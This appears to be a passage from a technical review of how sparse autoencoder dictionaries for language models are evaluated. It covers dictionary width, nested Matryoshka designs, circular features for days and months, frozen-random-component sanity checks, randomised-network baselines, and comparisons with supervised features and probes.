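Another of the eight measures tests whether a few latents contain all the information about a property. The researchers train a classifier to predict people's professions from texts in which profession and gender always go together, so it also learns to use gender. They then remove a small number of latents linked to gender and check whether the classifier predicts professions more accurately. For most designs, wider dictionaries did worse on this test.

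The decline remained when Karvonen and colleagues varied the number of latents they removed. This suggests that it does not occur simply because removing 20 latents changes a smaller part of a larger dictionary. They suspect that splitting or absorption spreads gender over more latents. However, this test is less trustworthy than the others. Shi and colleagues report that in a later audit on artificial data, 11 of 35 trained dictionaries scored higher than a reference that used the exact feature values.

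All the dictionaries in SAEBench had the same amount of training data, so the widest may have needed more. In an earlier study of networks trained on board games, Karvonen and colleagues found that wider dictionaries, with 8,192 latents rather than 4,096, better captured known properties of the board state. The usual measures of reconstruction and sparsity had not distinguished the two sizes.

None of this identifies a correct value of *R*. A researcher who wants narrow, easily described latents has reason to choose a large dictionary, but one who wants to find or remove a broad concept with a few latents may do better with a smaller one.

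### Nested dictionaries

Matryoshka autoencoders are designed to avoid this choice. They divide an ordered list of latents into nested groups, each containing the one before it, up to the full dictionary. Each group has to reconstruct the activations on its own, and the training loss adds up the errors of all these reconstructions.

This adds a penalty for absorption. Suppose that the first group contains the latent for "starts with S" but not the one for "short". If the general latent fires on "short", the first group reconstructs **g**₁ and misses **g**₂, with a squared error of 1. If the latent for "short" has absorbed the general feature, the first group reconstructs nothing and its squared error is 2. Absorption now lowers the total loss only if the benefit of lower activity in the full dictionary outweighs this additional error.

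Nesting removes some absorption but, by the same arithmetic, introduces some hedging, because each early group is a narrow dictionary. A first group without a latent for "short" reduces its error by mixing some of **g**₂ into the general latent.

In SAEBench, the Matryoshka design had the best scores for absorption and several related measures, despite somewhat worse reconstruction than the leading alternatives. The advantage was clearest when L0 was between 40 and 200 and often disappeared above that. The advantage also did not appear in the test with professions on Pythia-160M, a much smaller model. Karvonen and colleagues think small models may represent such concepts too weakly for the test to work.

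Absorption still occurs in these dictionaries. In *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026) trained Matryoshka dictionaries with 4,096 latents and replaced 30% of the tokens in the training text with "..." to break up features that usually occur together. The table shows their absorption scores; higher scores mean less absorption.

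| Model | L0 | Ordinary text | Masked text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 20 | 86.1 | 88.5 |
| Pythia-160M | 160 | 97.4 | 98.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 20 | 90.8 | 94.6 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 160 | 99.2 | 99.0 |

Masking helped most in the sparsest dictionaries, and allowing more active latents helped more than masking. It is also unclear why masking should reduce absorption of first letters. Masking can separate features that come from different words in a passage, but "short" begins with S regardless of the surrounding words.

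A nested dictionary orders its latents explicitly from general to specific, which could make splitting easier to interpret. But the researcher chooses the number and sizes of the groups before training. As Shi and colleagues note, the resulting hierarchy is not evidence that the network organises its features the same way.

### Latents as basic units

Differences between dictionary sizes would matter less if every dictionary drew on the same set of units and larger ones just included more of them. Leask and colleagues (2025), whose experiments Shi and colleagues review, call such units canonical and require them to be unique, complete and atomic (not divisible into smaller units).

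To test completeness, researchers moved latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one trained on the same activations. Adding all the latents whose directions were unlike any in the smaller dictionary reduced its squared reconstruction error by about 10%, so the smaller dictionary had missed some information.

Leask and colleagues tested whether latents were atomic by training a second sparse autoencoder, which they call a meta-SAE, on the directions of the first one's latents. The first dictionary had 49,152 latents for a layer of GPT-2. The second described their directions with 2,304 "meta-latents", about four of which were active for each direction. Chanin and colleagues cite an example from related work in which a latent for "Einstein" broke down into parts that included "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". The sparsity penalty encourages such combinations because one latent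 for the whole incurs a smaller penalty than a separate latent for each part.

The experiment shows that a latent with a clear description is not necessarily atomic, so the dictionary's 49,152 latents cannot be taken as 49,152 basic features. It does not establish that the layer has about 2,300 features, because the meta-latents explained only 55% of the variation in the directions, and Leask and colleagues chose the number of meta-latents in advance. The experiment also used only the dictionary's weights, so it did not test whether the network itself computes with "German" and "physicist" or treats Einstein as a unit.

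### Different random starting points

Even at the same width, two training runs may produce different dictionaries because each starts from random weights. As a control, Leask and colleagues trained two dictionaries of 3,072 latents from different starting weights. Of the latents in the first, 94% matched a latent in the second with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

The training objective affects whether separate runs find similar latents. Shi and colleagues report that, in one set of experiments, ordinary autoencoders found similar latents from different starting points, while autoencoders trained only to preserve the model's output did not. Runs can also agree because they share a starting point. One design appeared unusually stable for this reason, and it lost that advantage when researchers started its runs independently.

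The percentage of latents that match across runs does not show what the unmatched ones represent. Gerasimov and colleagues (2026), also reviewed by Shi and colleagues, estimated how likely each latent was to reappear in a new run. Latents that reliably reappeared carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and predict the next token. Unstable latents had little effect individually and responded mostly to rare details of spelling or wording.

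As a group, however, the unstable latents stayed within low-dimensional subspaces that recurred from run to run. For example, one run might cover a plane with directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another with directions at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. No direction in one set has a cosine similarity above 0.5 with any in the other, so a comparison of latents would find no matches, although both runs cover the same plane. Gerasimov and colleagues also built artificial data with this property, and their autoencoders recovered the correct subspace but not the same individual latents.

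Adding up all the different latents from many runs would therefore overcount. The three directions in each run span only two dimensions, and a third run could add three more directions without adding information. For such parts of a layer, the dimension of the recurring subspace is better defined than the number of latents.

### Circles for days and months

A recurring subspace may itself be the feature. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) define a feature with several dimensions as irreducible if no rotation or shift of the axes separates it into independent parts or into parts that never occur together. Latitude and longitude would be reducible if they varied independently. A set of dog breeds, each with its own direction, would also be reducible, because only one breed occurs at a time.

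Engels and colleagues looked for irreducible features with sparse autoencoders. If a feature fills a plane, two latents at right angles can cover part of it, but both have to be active for most points. With many latents pointing in different directions within the plane, fewer need to be active for each point. The researchers therefore grouped latents with similar directions, reconstructed the activations from one group at a time and examined the resulting points.

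In GPT-2, one group of latents represented the days of the week in order around a circle, and two others did the same for the months and for the years of the twentieth century. Mistral 7B, a larger model, also had circles for days and months. Engels and colleagues first noticed the GPT-2 circles by eye, and their statistical tests then ranked the three groups 9th, 15th and 28th out of 1,000.

Latents can look perfectly monosemantic even when they represent such a circle. If the seven days lie at equal distances around a circle of radius 1, neighbouring directions have a dot product of 0.62. A latent with its threshold at that value fires on only one day. Seven such latents can reconstruct all the days exactly, with only one active at a time. A researcher who inspected them would count seven features, but Engels and colleagues would count one two-dimensional feature.

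To test whether models use the circles, the researchers gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 prompts about days and 125 of 144 about months, and Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143 right. GPT-2 got only 8 and 10 right, so its circles apparently did not help it with this task.

The patching test then changed a model's internal activations while it answered:

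1. Find the plane in which the activations for the starting day form a circle.
2. Move the point on the circle from the original day to another day, such as from Monday to Thursday.
3. Replace everything outside the plane with its average over all the questions.
4. Run the rest of the model and check whether its answer moves towards the one that is correct for the new day.

In the early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this changed the answers almost as much as replacing the entire activation vector. Because the third step removes other information about the original day, this result shows that the circle was enough to determine the starting day for the later layers.

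In Mistral 7B, Engels and colleagues also tested the plane they had found through the autoencoder. At the layer where the autoencoder was trained, this plane worked nearly as well as one fitted to the questions. Two layers earlier, it still worked, while the plane fitted to the questions at the original layer had almost no effect. The latents had therefore captured, as a group, something that the model used, although no single latent represented it.

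### Circles made from single directions

Prieto and colleagues offer a different explanation for such circles, in which every month is a separate feature with its own direction. The circle appears when the network squeezes the twelve features into a few dimensions. Suppose that two months occur together more often the closer they are in the year, with December next to January. Apart from a component that all the months share, the two patterns that best summarise these correlations are a cosine and a sine that complete one cycle per year. Month *j* then lies at

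$$(\cos 30j^\circ,\ \sin 30j^\circ),$$

so the months form a circle even though each is a single feature.

The patching test does not rule this out, because moving a point around the circle also changes its dot products with all twelve month directions. Later layers could be using either the angle or the separate months. Engels and colleagues also found that phrases such as "very early on Monday" fall on the side of the neighbouring day. A continuous representation of time would place them there, but so could a mixture of the features for the two days.

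They also moved the activation to many other points inside and outside the circle, and concluded that Mistral 7B encodes the day in the angle. But a model with seven separate directions, one for each day, could produce the same result. If it picked the day whose direction had the largest dot product with the point, its choice would also depend only on the angle.

The two accounts give different numbers of features for the same activations. If each month is a separate feature, the twelve features are in superposition and twelve latents is the right number. If the months form a single circular feature, the layer holds one feature in two dimensions, and the twelve latents are samples of it. Shi and colleagues regard the question as open. Engels and colleagues found few other interpretable examples of such features, and do not know whether they are rare or their method missed them.

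### Curves with no natural number of latents

Days and months at least suggest a number of latents, because there are seven of one and twelve of the other. A quantity that varies continuously does not. Suppose that a feature can lie anywhere on a circle and the autoencoder may use one latent at a time. With *m* latents at equal distances around the circle, the average share of the squared length that the reconstruction misses is

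$$\frac12\left(1-\frac{\sin(2\pi/m)}{2\pi/m}\right).$$

| Latents on the circle | Share missed |
|---|---|
| 4 | 18% |
| 8 | 5.0% |
| 16 | 1.3% |
| 32 | 0.3% |

Each doubling of the number of latents cuts the error to roughly a quarter but never eliminates it. Four latents, one for each direction along two axes, could reconstruct every point exactly if two were active at once. The sparsity penalty discourages this solution because the four latents' total activity averages about 1.27, while a single active latent contributes at most 1. A wider dictionary will therefore keep adding latents to a single feature. This could also contribute to the smooth curve of error against sparsity that Cunningham and colleagues found.

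Something similar happens in language models. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 report by Gurnee and colleagues on a task in which a model has to keep count of characters. The model represents the count along a curve in a low-dimensional space and manipulates that curve in its computation. The dictionary divides the curve among different latents for different ranges of the count. Each latent has a sensible description, but a list of these descriptions would not show that the latents belong to one quantity.

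In another study that Shi and colleagues review, Bhalla and colleagues (2026) tested five autoencoder designs on curved features in Llama 3.1 8B. The reconstruction of a curve kept improving as they added latents, well beyond the number of dimensions that the curve occupied. A dictionary that represented the curve by a compact set of axes would have needed only a few latents. Individual latents responded to limited stretches of a curve. Among the latents for years, some responded to a decade and others to the last digit.

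To count features, researchers would first have to regroup these latents. Engels and colleagues grouped latents by the similarity of their directions, but in Llama 3.1 8B this method failed to separate the groups for colours, days and temperatures. Bhalla and colleagues separated them by grouping latents that fired together. Nobody has compared the two methods on features whose correct grouping is known, so researchers can't yet tell how much grouping would lower the count for a real dictionary.

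## Tests against random and supervised baselines

The scores in earlier sections are evidence of separated features only if they depend on what the dictionary has learned about the network. Researchers test this with controls that remove some of the learning from either the dictionary or the network, then repeat the scoring. If the scores barely change, the removed learning doesn't explain them. For a supervised baseline, researchers instead use labels to build features for a task, then check how close the dictionary comes to them.

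### Good reconstruction without the right directions

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) began with artificial data whose features they knew. They drew 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions and made each feature active on 0.625% of inputs, so an average input contained 20 active features, with values around 1. They gave their dictionaries 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20 to match the data. They compared each true direction with the closest decoder direction.

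The tests compared the TopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka and BatchTopK designs. BatchTopK keeps the largest activations across a whole batch of inputs, so some inputs can have more active latents than others. The TopK dictionary recovered 99.9% of the features. The other three explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. In the BatchTopK dictionary, only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a match with a cosine similarity above 0.8.

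In a second test, the most common features were active on about 6% of inputs and the rarest on about 3 in a million. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7–9%, almost all of them among the most frequent. On the synthetic benchmark with 16,384 features, TopK again came closest to the true directions. With 100 active latents, its average best match was 0.83. BatchTopK's was 0.49, although it still explained 89% of the variance.

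Interference between features makes the first test harder than it looks. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.1, so 20 active features of value 1 shift the reading of any other feature by about 0.45. About 40 of the 3,180 absent features would have readings above 1, compared with about 10 of the 20 present ones. Even an encoder that read along the correct directions and kept the 20 largest readings would pick roughly 13 absent features and 7 present ones. Recovery may therefore be better in a layer with thousands of dimensions. But TopK found the directions, so the data contained enough information to do so, and the other designs explained two thirds of the variance without finding them.

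### Dictionaries with frozen random parts

Nobody knows the true directions in a real layer, so Korznikov and colleagues prevented parts of the dictionary from learning. They trained dictionaries with 73,728 latents (*R* = 32) on the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B, using 500 million tokens, and compared them with three controls:

- **Frozen decoder.** The decoder directions keep their random starting values, while the encoder learns as usual.
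- **Soft-frozen decoder.** Each decoder direction can move, but its cosine similarity with its random starting direction must stay at or above 0.8. The encoder learns as usual.
- **Frozen encoder.** The encoder directions keep their random starting values. Training adjusts only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

The researchers scored all of the autoencoders on commonly used tests. In single-latent probing, they use one latent to predict whether a text has a property such as positive sentiment, and guessing gives a score of 0.5. In causal editing, they transfer latent values from one word to another, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris". A successful edit makes the model place Paris in Japan without changing other facts, such as the language spoken there. The score is the average of success at changing the target fact and at preserving the others.

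The table gives the averages over three training runs for BatchTopK dictionaries with an L0 of 160 in layer 12.

| Dictionary | Variance explained | Single-latent probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The interpretability test measured how accurately a language model could use a latent's description to judge which of 100 text sequences activated the latent. Half of the sequences did. The model's accuracy was 0.90 for the fully trained dictionary and 0.88 for the one with the soft-frozen decoder.

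In their abstract, Korznikov and colleagues report that the controls match trained dictionaries, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. The three control scores come from more than one control. The frozen decoder scored 0.69 on probing but did badly at editing, while the soft-frozen decoder scored 0.73 on editing but only 0.66 on probing.

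Both decoder controls still let the encoder learn freely. The encoder determines when a latent fires, and the probing and interpretability tests depend only on that, so the controls do not remove what these tests measure. They do show that a latent's firing pattern can be easy to describe even when its decoder direction is random or has barely moved.

The frozen encoder is the more relevant control for these tests, and it did worse, with only about 30% of its latents having an interpretability score above 0.7. Its probing score was still well above 0.5, although even the best of 73,728 random directions would typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.09 with any given feature. A probing score in that range therefore does not require a latent that closely matches the property.

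The soft-frozen decoder is less random than its name suggests. A decoder direction that satisfies the limit can have the form

$$\mathbf{f} = 0.8\,\mathbf{r} + 0.6\,\mathbf{u},$$

where **r** is the random starting direction and **u** is any direction at right angles to it. In 2,304 dimensions, **r** is almost at right angles to any given feature, so training can choose a **u** that points almost exactly along the feature. The resulting cosine similarity is about 0.6, while two random directions typically overlap by about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a soft-frozen direction has practically no chance of matching an arbitrary feature. This is true of a close match, but the direction can still point substantially towards the feature.

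They also tried a stricter limit of 0.95, which caps the similarity to a feature at about 0.31. The variance explained fell from 0.79 to 0.69, but the probing score fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68. The control's ability to move towards features therefore explains little of its success on probing and editing.

The editing scores need a different baseline of about 0.5, because an edit that does nothing would fail to change the target fact but preserve all the others. In layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, trained dictionaries scored between 0.51 and 0.53, and the controls between 0.48 and 0.52. One control for Llama scored 0.485 even though it explained none of the variance and was at chance in probing. The test provides little information about these layers because even the trained dictionaries hardly changed the target facts. In layer 12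 of Gemma-2-2B, where editing worked better, the trained dictionary scored 0.22 above the baseline and the frozen decoder only 0.05 above it.

Across all layers and designs, trained dictionaries were significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons. Each comparison used only three runs per dictionary, so the dictionaries were not necessarily equally good where there was no significant difference. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, not of the method itself. They recommend reporting the gap between a new design and all three controls on each test.

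### Networks with random weights

The other kind of control trains the dictionary normally, but on a network with some or all of its weights randomised. Heap and colleagues did this with Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one version, they replaced every weight with random noise with the same mean and variance as the original weight matrix. In another, they kept the trained token embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the model's input, and randomised the rest.

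The comparison used TopK dictionaries with *R* = 64 and 32 active latents. A language model described 100 latents from each dictionary, then used the descriptions to judge whether marked tokens in a text had activated the latent. The scores for these judgements overlapped between the trained and randomised versions of the largest model. The gap was wider in the smallest models, which fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that such scores could distinguish trained from random one-layer transformers.

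A further control suggests where the high scores come from. Heap and colleagues gave the trained model a new random vector every time a token occurred, so that the same word never had the same vector twice. The scores then fell almost to chance. Descriptions of latents in randomised models probably work because each token still has a consistent vector. If a layer multiplies its input by a random matrix *W*, the result is

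$$W(a_1\mathbf{g}_1 + \dots + a_n\mathbf{g}_n) = a_1(W\mathbf{g}_1) + \dots + a_n(W\mathbf{g}_n),$$

which contains the same features with the same values, in new directions. A dictionary can therefore still find a latent for a particular word, and "fires on the word 'the'" is an easy description to test. Real layers are not linear, but Heap and colleagues found that small random networks with a ReLU also produced outputs that a sparse dictionary could reconstruct well. With word vectors as input, the outputs were even easier to reconstruct sparsely than the inputs.

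However, Heap and colleagues found that the dictionaries from trained and randomised models differed in how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while in randomised models they continued to respond to one or a few. Interpretability scores don't reflect this difference because a latent doesn't score higher for representing something more abstract than a word.

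Networks trained on board games give a different result. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024), Karvonen, Wright and colleagues studied transformers that had learned chess and Othello only from lists of moves. The chess model, trained on 16 million human games, predicts a legal move 99.8% of the time, and a linear classifier can recover the board state from its activations. According to Heap and colleagues' summary of the study, sparse autoencoders extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from models with random weights.

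The two results are compatible because a test based on the state of the board measures something the network has computed, while an interpretability score can be high for properties already present in the input. For example, a latent that fires whenever the text contains the move "Nf3" is easy to describe and could exist in a random network, but it cannot show whether the knight is still on that square twenty moves later. To represent that, the network has to combine information from all the moves, which it learns to do in training.

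Heap and colleagues offer another explanation. Meaningful properties of language are often rare, such as the presence of the word "serendipitous", so the input already has a sparse structure that matches its meaning. Useful concepts in chess, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) provides some support for this, because it found far more active latents in dictionaries for an Othello model than in dictionaries for language models. In the Othello model's late MLPs, the average number of active latents was close to the model's width of 128. A random network on a board game would then have less sparse, meaningful structure to pass on from its input. Both explanations may be correct, and testing a random language model for a property that a trained one has to compute would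 help to separate them.

### Supervised features for one task

Comparing a dictionary with random controls measures how much it gains from learning, but not how good it could be. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) addressed this in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* by building features from labels. They used GPT-2 Small on indirect object identification, the task on which Cunningham and colleagues had tested edits. They described each sentence by three attributes: the name the model should give, the name that occurs twice, and the order in which the two names first appear.

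For each value *v* of an attribute, such as "Mary" for the correct name, they calculated a feature direction from the activation vectors:

$$\mathbf{u}_v = \text{average of } \mathbf{x} \text{ over sentences with } v \;-\; \text{average of } \mathbf{x} \text{ over all sentences}$$

The experiment changed the correct name from Mary to Anna by subtracting the feature for Mary and adding the one for Anna. The model's answer was then compared with its answer when the actual activations from a sentence with Anna were inserted instead. The two answers agreed more than 80% of the time for every attribute. The layer's activations can therefore be split into a few directions that control this task, and the test is whether an autoencoder finds an equally useful set without labels.

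Makelov and colleagues allowed edits to use any latents, whether or not they matched the three attributes. For each sentence, an algorithm chose a limited number of latents to remove or add to bring the activation vector as close as possible to the target. Dictionaries trained on sentences from the task could change the order of the names with two to six latents, and could change the correct name to a small extent. Dictionaries trained on general web text often needed 32 or more latents for a noticeable effect.

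They also trained dictionaries on the task sentences with the decoder frozen at random directions. These did much worse than the fully trained task dictionaries, so learning the directions mattered. In Korznikov and colleagues' editing test, the frozen decoder also did poorly, but the soft-frozen decoder succeeded. The test on task sentences may be stricter because it limits the number of latents. Enough random directions can add up to almost any change, but two or six usually cannot.

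Dictionaries trained on web text, the kind researchers normally use, did only about as well as the frozen ones. The comparison is uneven because the frozen dictionaries' encoders had learned from task sentences and the web-text dictionaries had not. Makelov and colleagues also did not tune their dictionaries thoroughly. A fairer test would train the frozen dictionaries' encoders on web text too.

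The supervised features also showed that, in one attention head, the correct name and the repeated name influenced the model's answer about equally. Yet the autoencoders learned many latents for individual correct names and few for repeated ones, over a wide range of dictionary sizes and sparsity penalties. Makelov and colleagues call this "feature occlusion". The supervised features for the correct names were slightly longer, and when the researchers shrank them in the activations, the autoencoders learned more latents for the repeated names. Reconstruction error depends on how large a feature is, not on how much the network uses it, so a dictionary can miss a feature that matters to the output.

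### Matching directions that never fire

A dictionary can contain a feature's direction without having a latent that detects the feature. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, tested this in a toy network that had 32 features and eight dimensions and represented 22 of the features well. In each of two TopK dictionaries of 128 latents, he matched each of the 22 features to the latent with the most similar decoder direction. One dictionary allowed four active latents per input and the other allowed 13, far more than the one or two features in an average input.

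For each pair, he presented the feature alone, set the matched latent to zero and measured the effect on the network's output. In the dictionary with four active latents, the median effect on the correct feature was about 169 times the average effect on the others. In the other dictionary, 17 of the 22 matched latents never fired, so setting them to zero had no effect.

Bal's abstract gives this 77% as a share of the features that passed a standard recovery test (cosine similarity of at least 0.90), but the 17 are out of all 22 matched pairs, and he names only one of them as having passed. When he repeated the experiment with stricter control of numerical differences, 18 features passed in the weaker dictionary and 3 of their latents never fired. In the better one, all 22 passed and 2 latents never fired. The results also vary greatly between training runs. The weaker configuration had earlier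 recovered only 11% of the features on average.

The two silent latents in the better dictionary had cosine similarities above 0.999. Each involved a pair of features that the network stored in opposite directions. The matching procedure ignored the sign of the similarity, so it assigned both features to the same latent. Because of the ReLU, that latent fired for one feature and never for the other. Pushing opposite to the latent's direction still strongly increased the second feature's output. A researcher could therefore use the direction to change the network's behaviour, but could not use the latent to detect the second feature.

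This may be due more to the matching than to the dictionary. A latent cannot have a negative value, so one that points away from a feature cannot help to reconstruct it. If the dictionary reconstructs the second feature at all, it must use other latents, and one of them may point in the right direction but have a slightly lower similarity than the best match. Bal tested only the best match for each feature, so he did not rule out that another latent detects the second one.

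He also applied the test to a published dictionary for GPT-2 Small, using 83 concepts with eight positive and eight negative prompts each. Only seven concepts had a matching latent, even with a threshold of 0.5, and one of those latents never fired. Seven cases are too few for a useful estimate of how common the problem is. One latent was the nearest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. It may be polysemantic, or the concept directions, each estimated from only 16 prompts, may share something unrelated to the concepts.

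### Comparisons with ordinary classifiers

The obvious baseline for detecting a property is a classifier trained directly on the layer's activations. Korznikov and colleagues cite *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful? A Case Study in Sparse Probing* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that sparse autoencoders generalise poorly across tasks and settings. They also cite two studies in which simpler methods often did better on practical tasks. A 2026 reply is titled *Actually, sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines*. Better or worse performance than a baseline would not establish whether the latents separate the network's features.

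A dictionary can do worse than a supervised classifier even if it has separated the features perfectly. For example, suppose a feature is at right angles to all the others, and its values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 when it is present. A latent that points exactly along this feature and fires only above 0.3 never responds to anything else, but it misses 30% of the cases in which the feature is present. A classifier trained on labelled activations can learn the same direction with a threshold close to zero and miss almost none.

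The code contains no information that the activations lack, so with unlimited labelled data, the best possible classifier on the activations does at least as well as the best one on the code. The dictionary's main advantage is that it learns without labels, so a test with plenty of labels for a known property is unlikely to reveal that advantage.

A dictionary can also outperform the baselines without having separated any meanings, because a narrow set of texts may not reveal a latent's other meanings, just as it may not reveal a neuron's. Shi and colleagues place successful probes near the bottom of their scale of evidence because a probe shows only that a property can be read from the activations. Stronger claims require changing the feature and measuring the effect on the network's behaviour. The choice of texts still matters. If a latent responds to both French and cooking, an edit to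 it could look correct on French recipes, and the error would appear only on other French texts or on English recipes.
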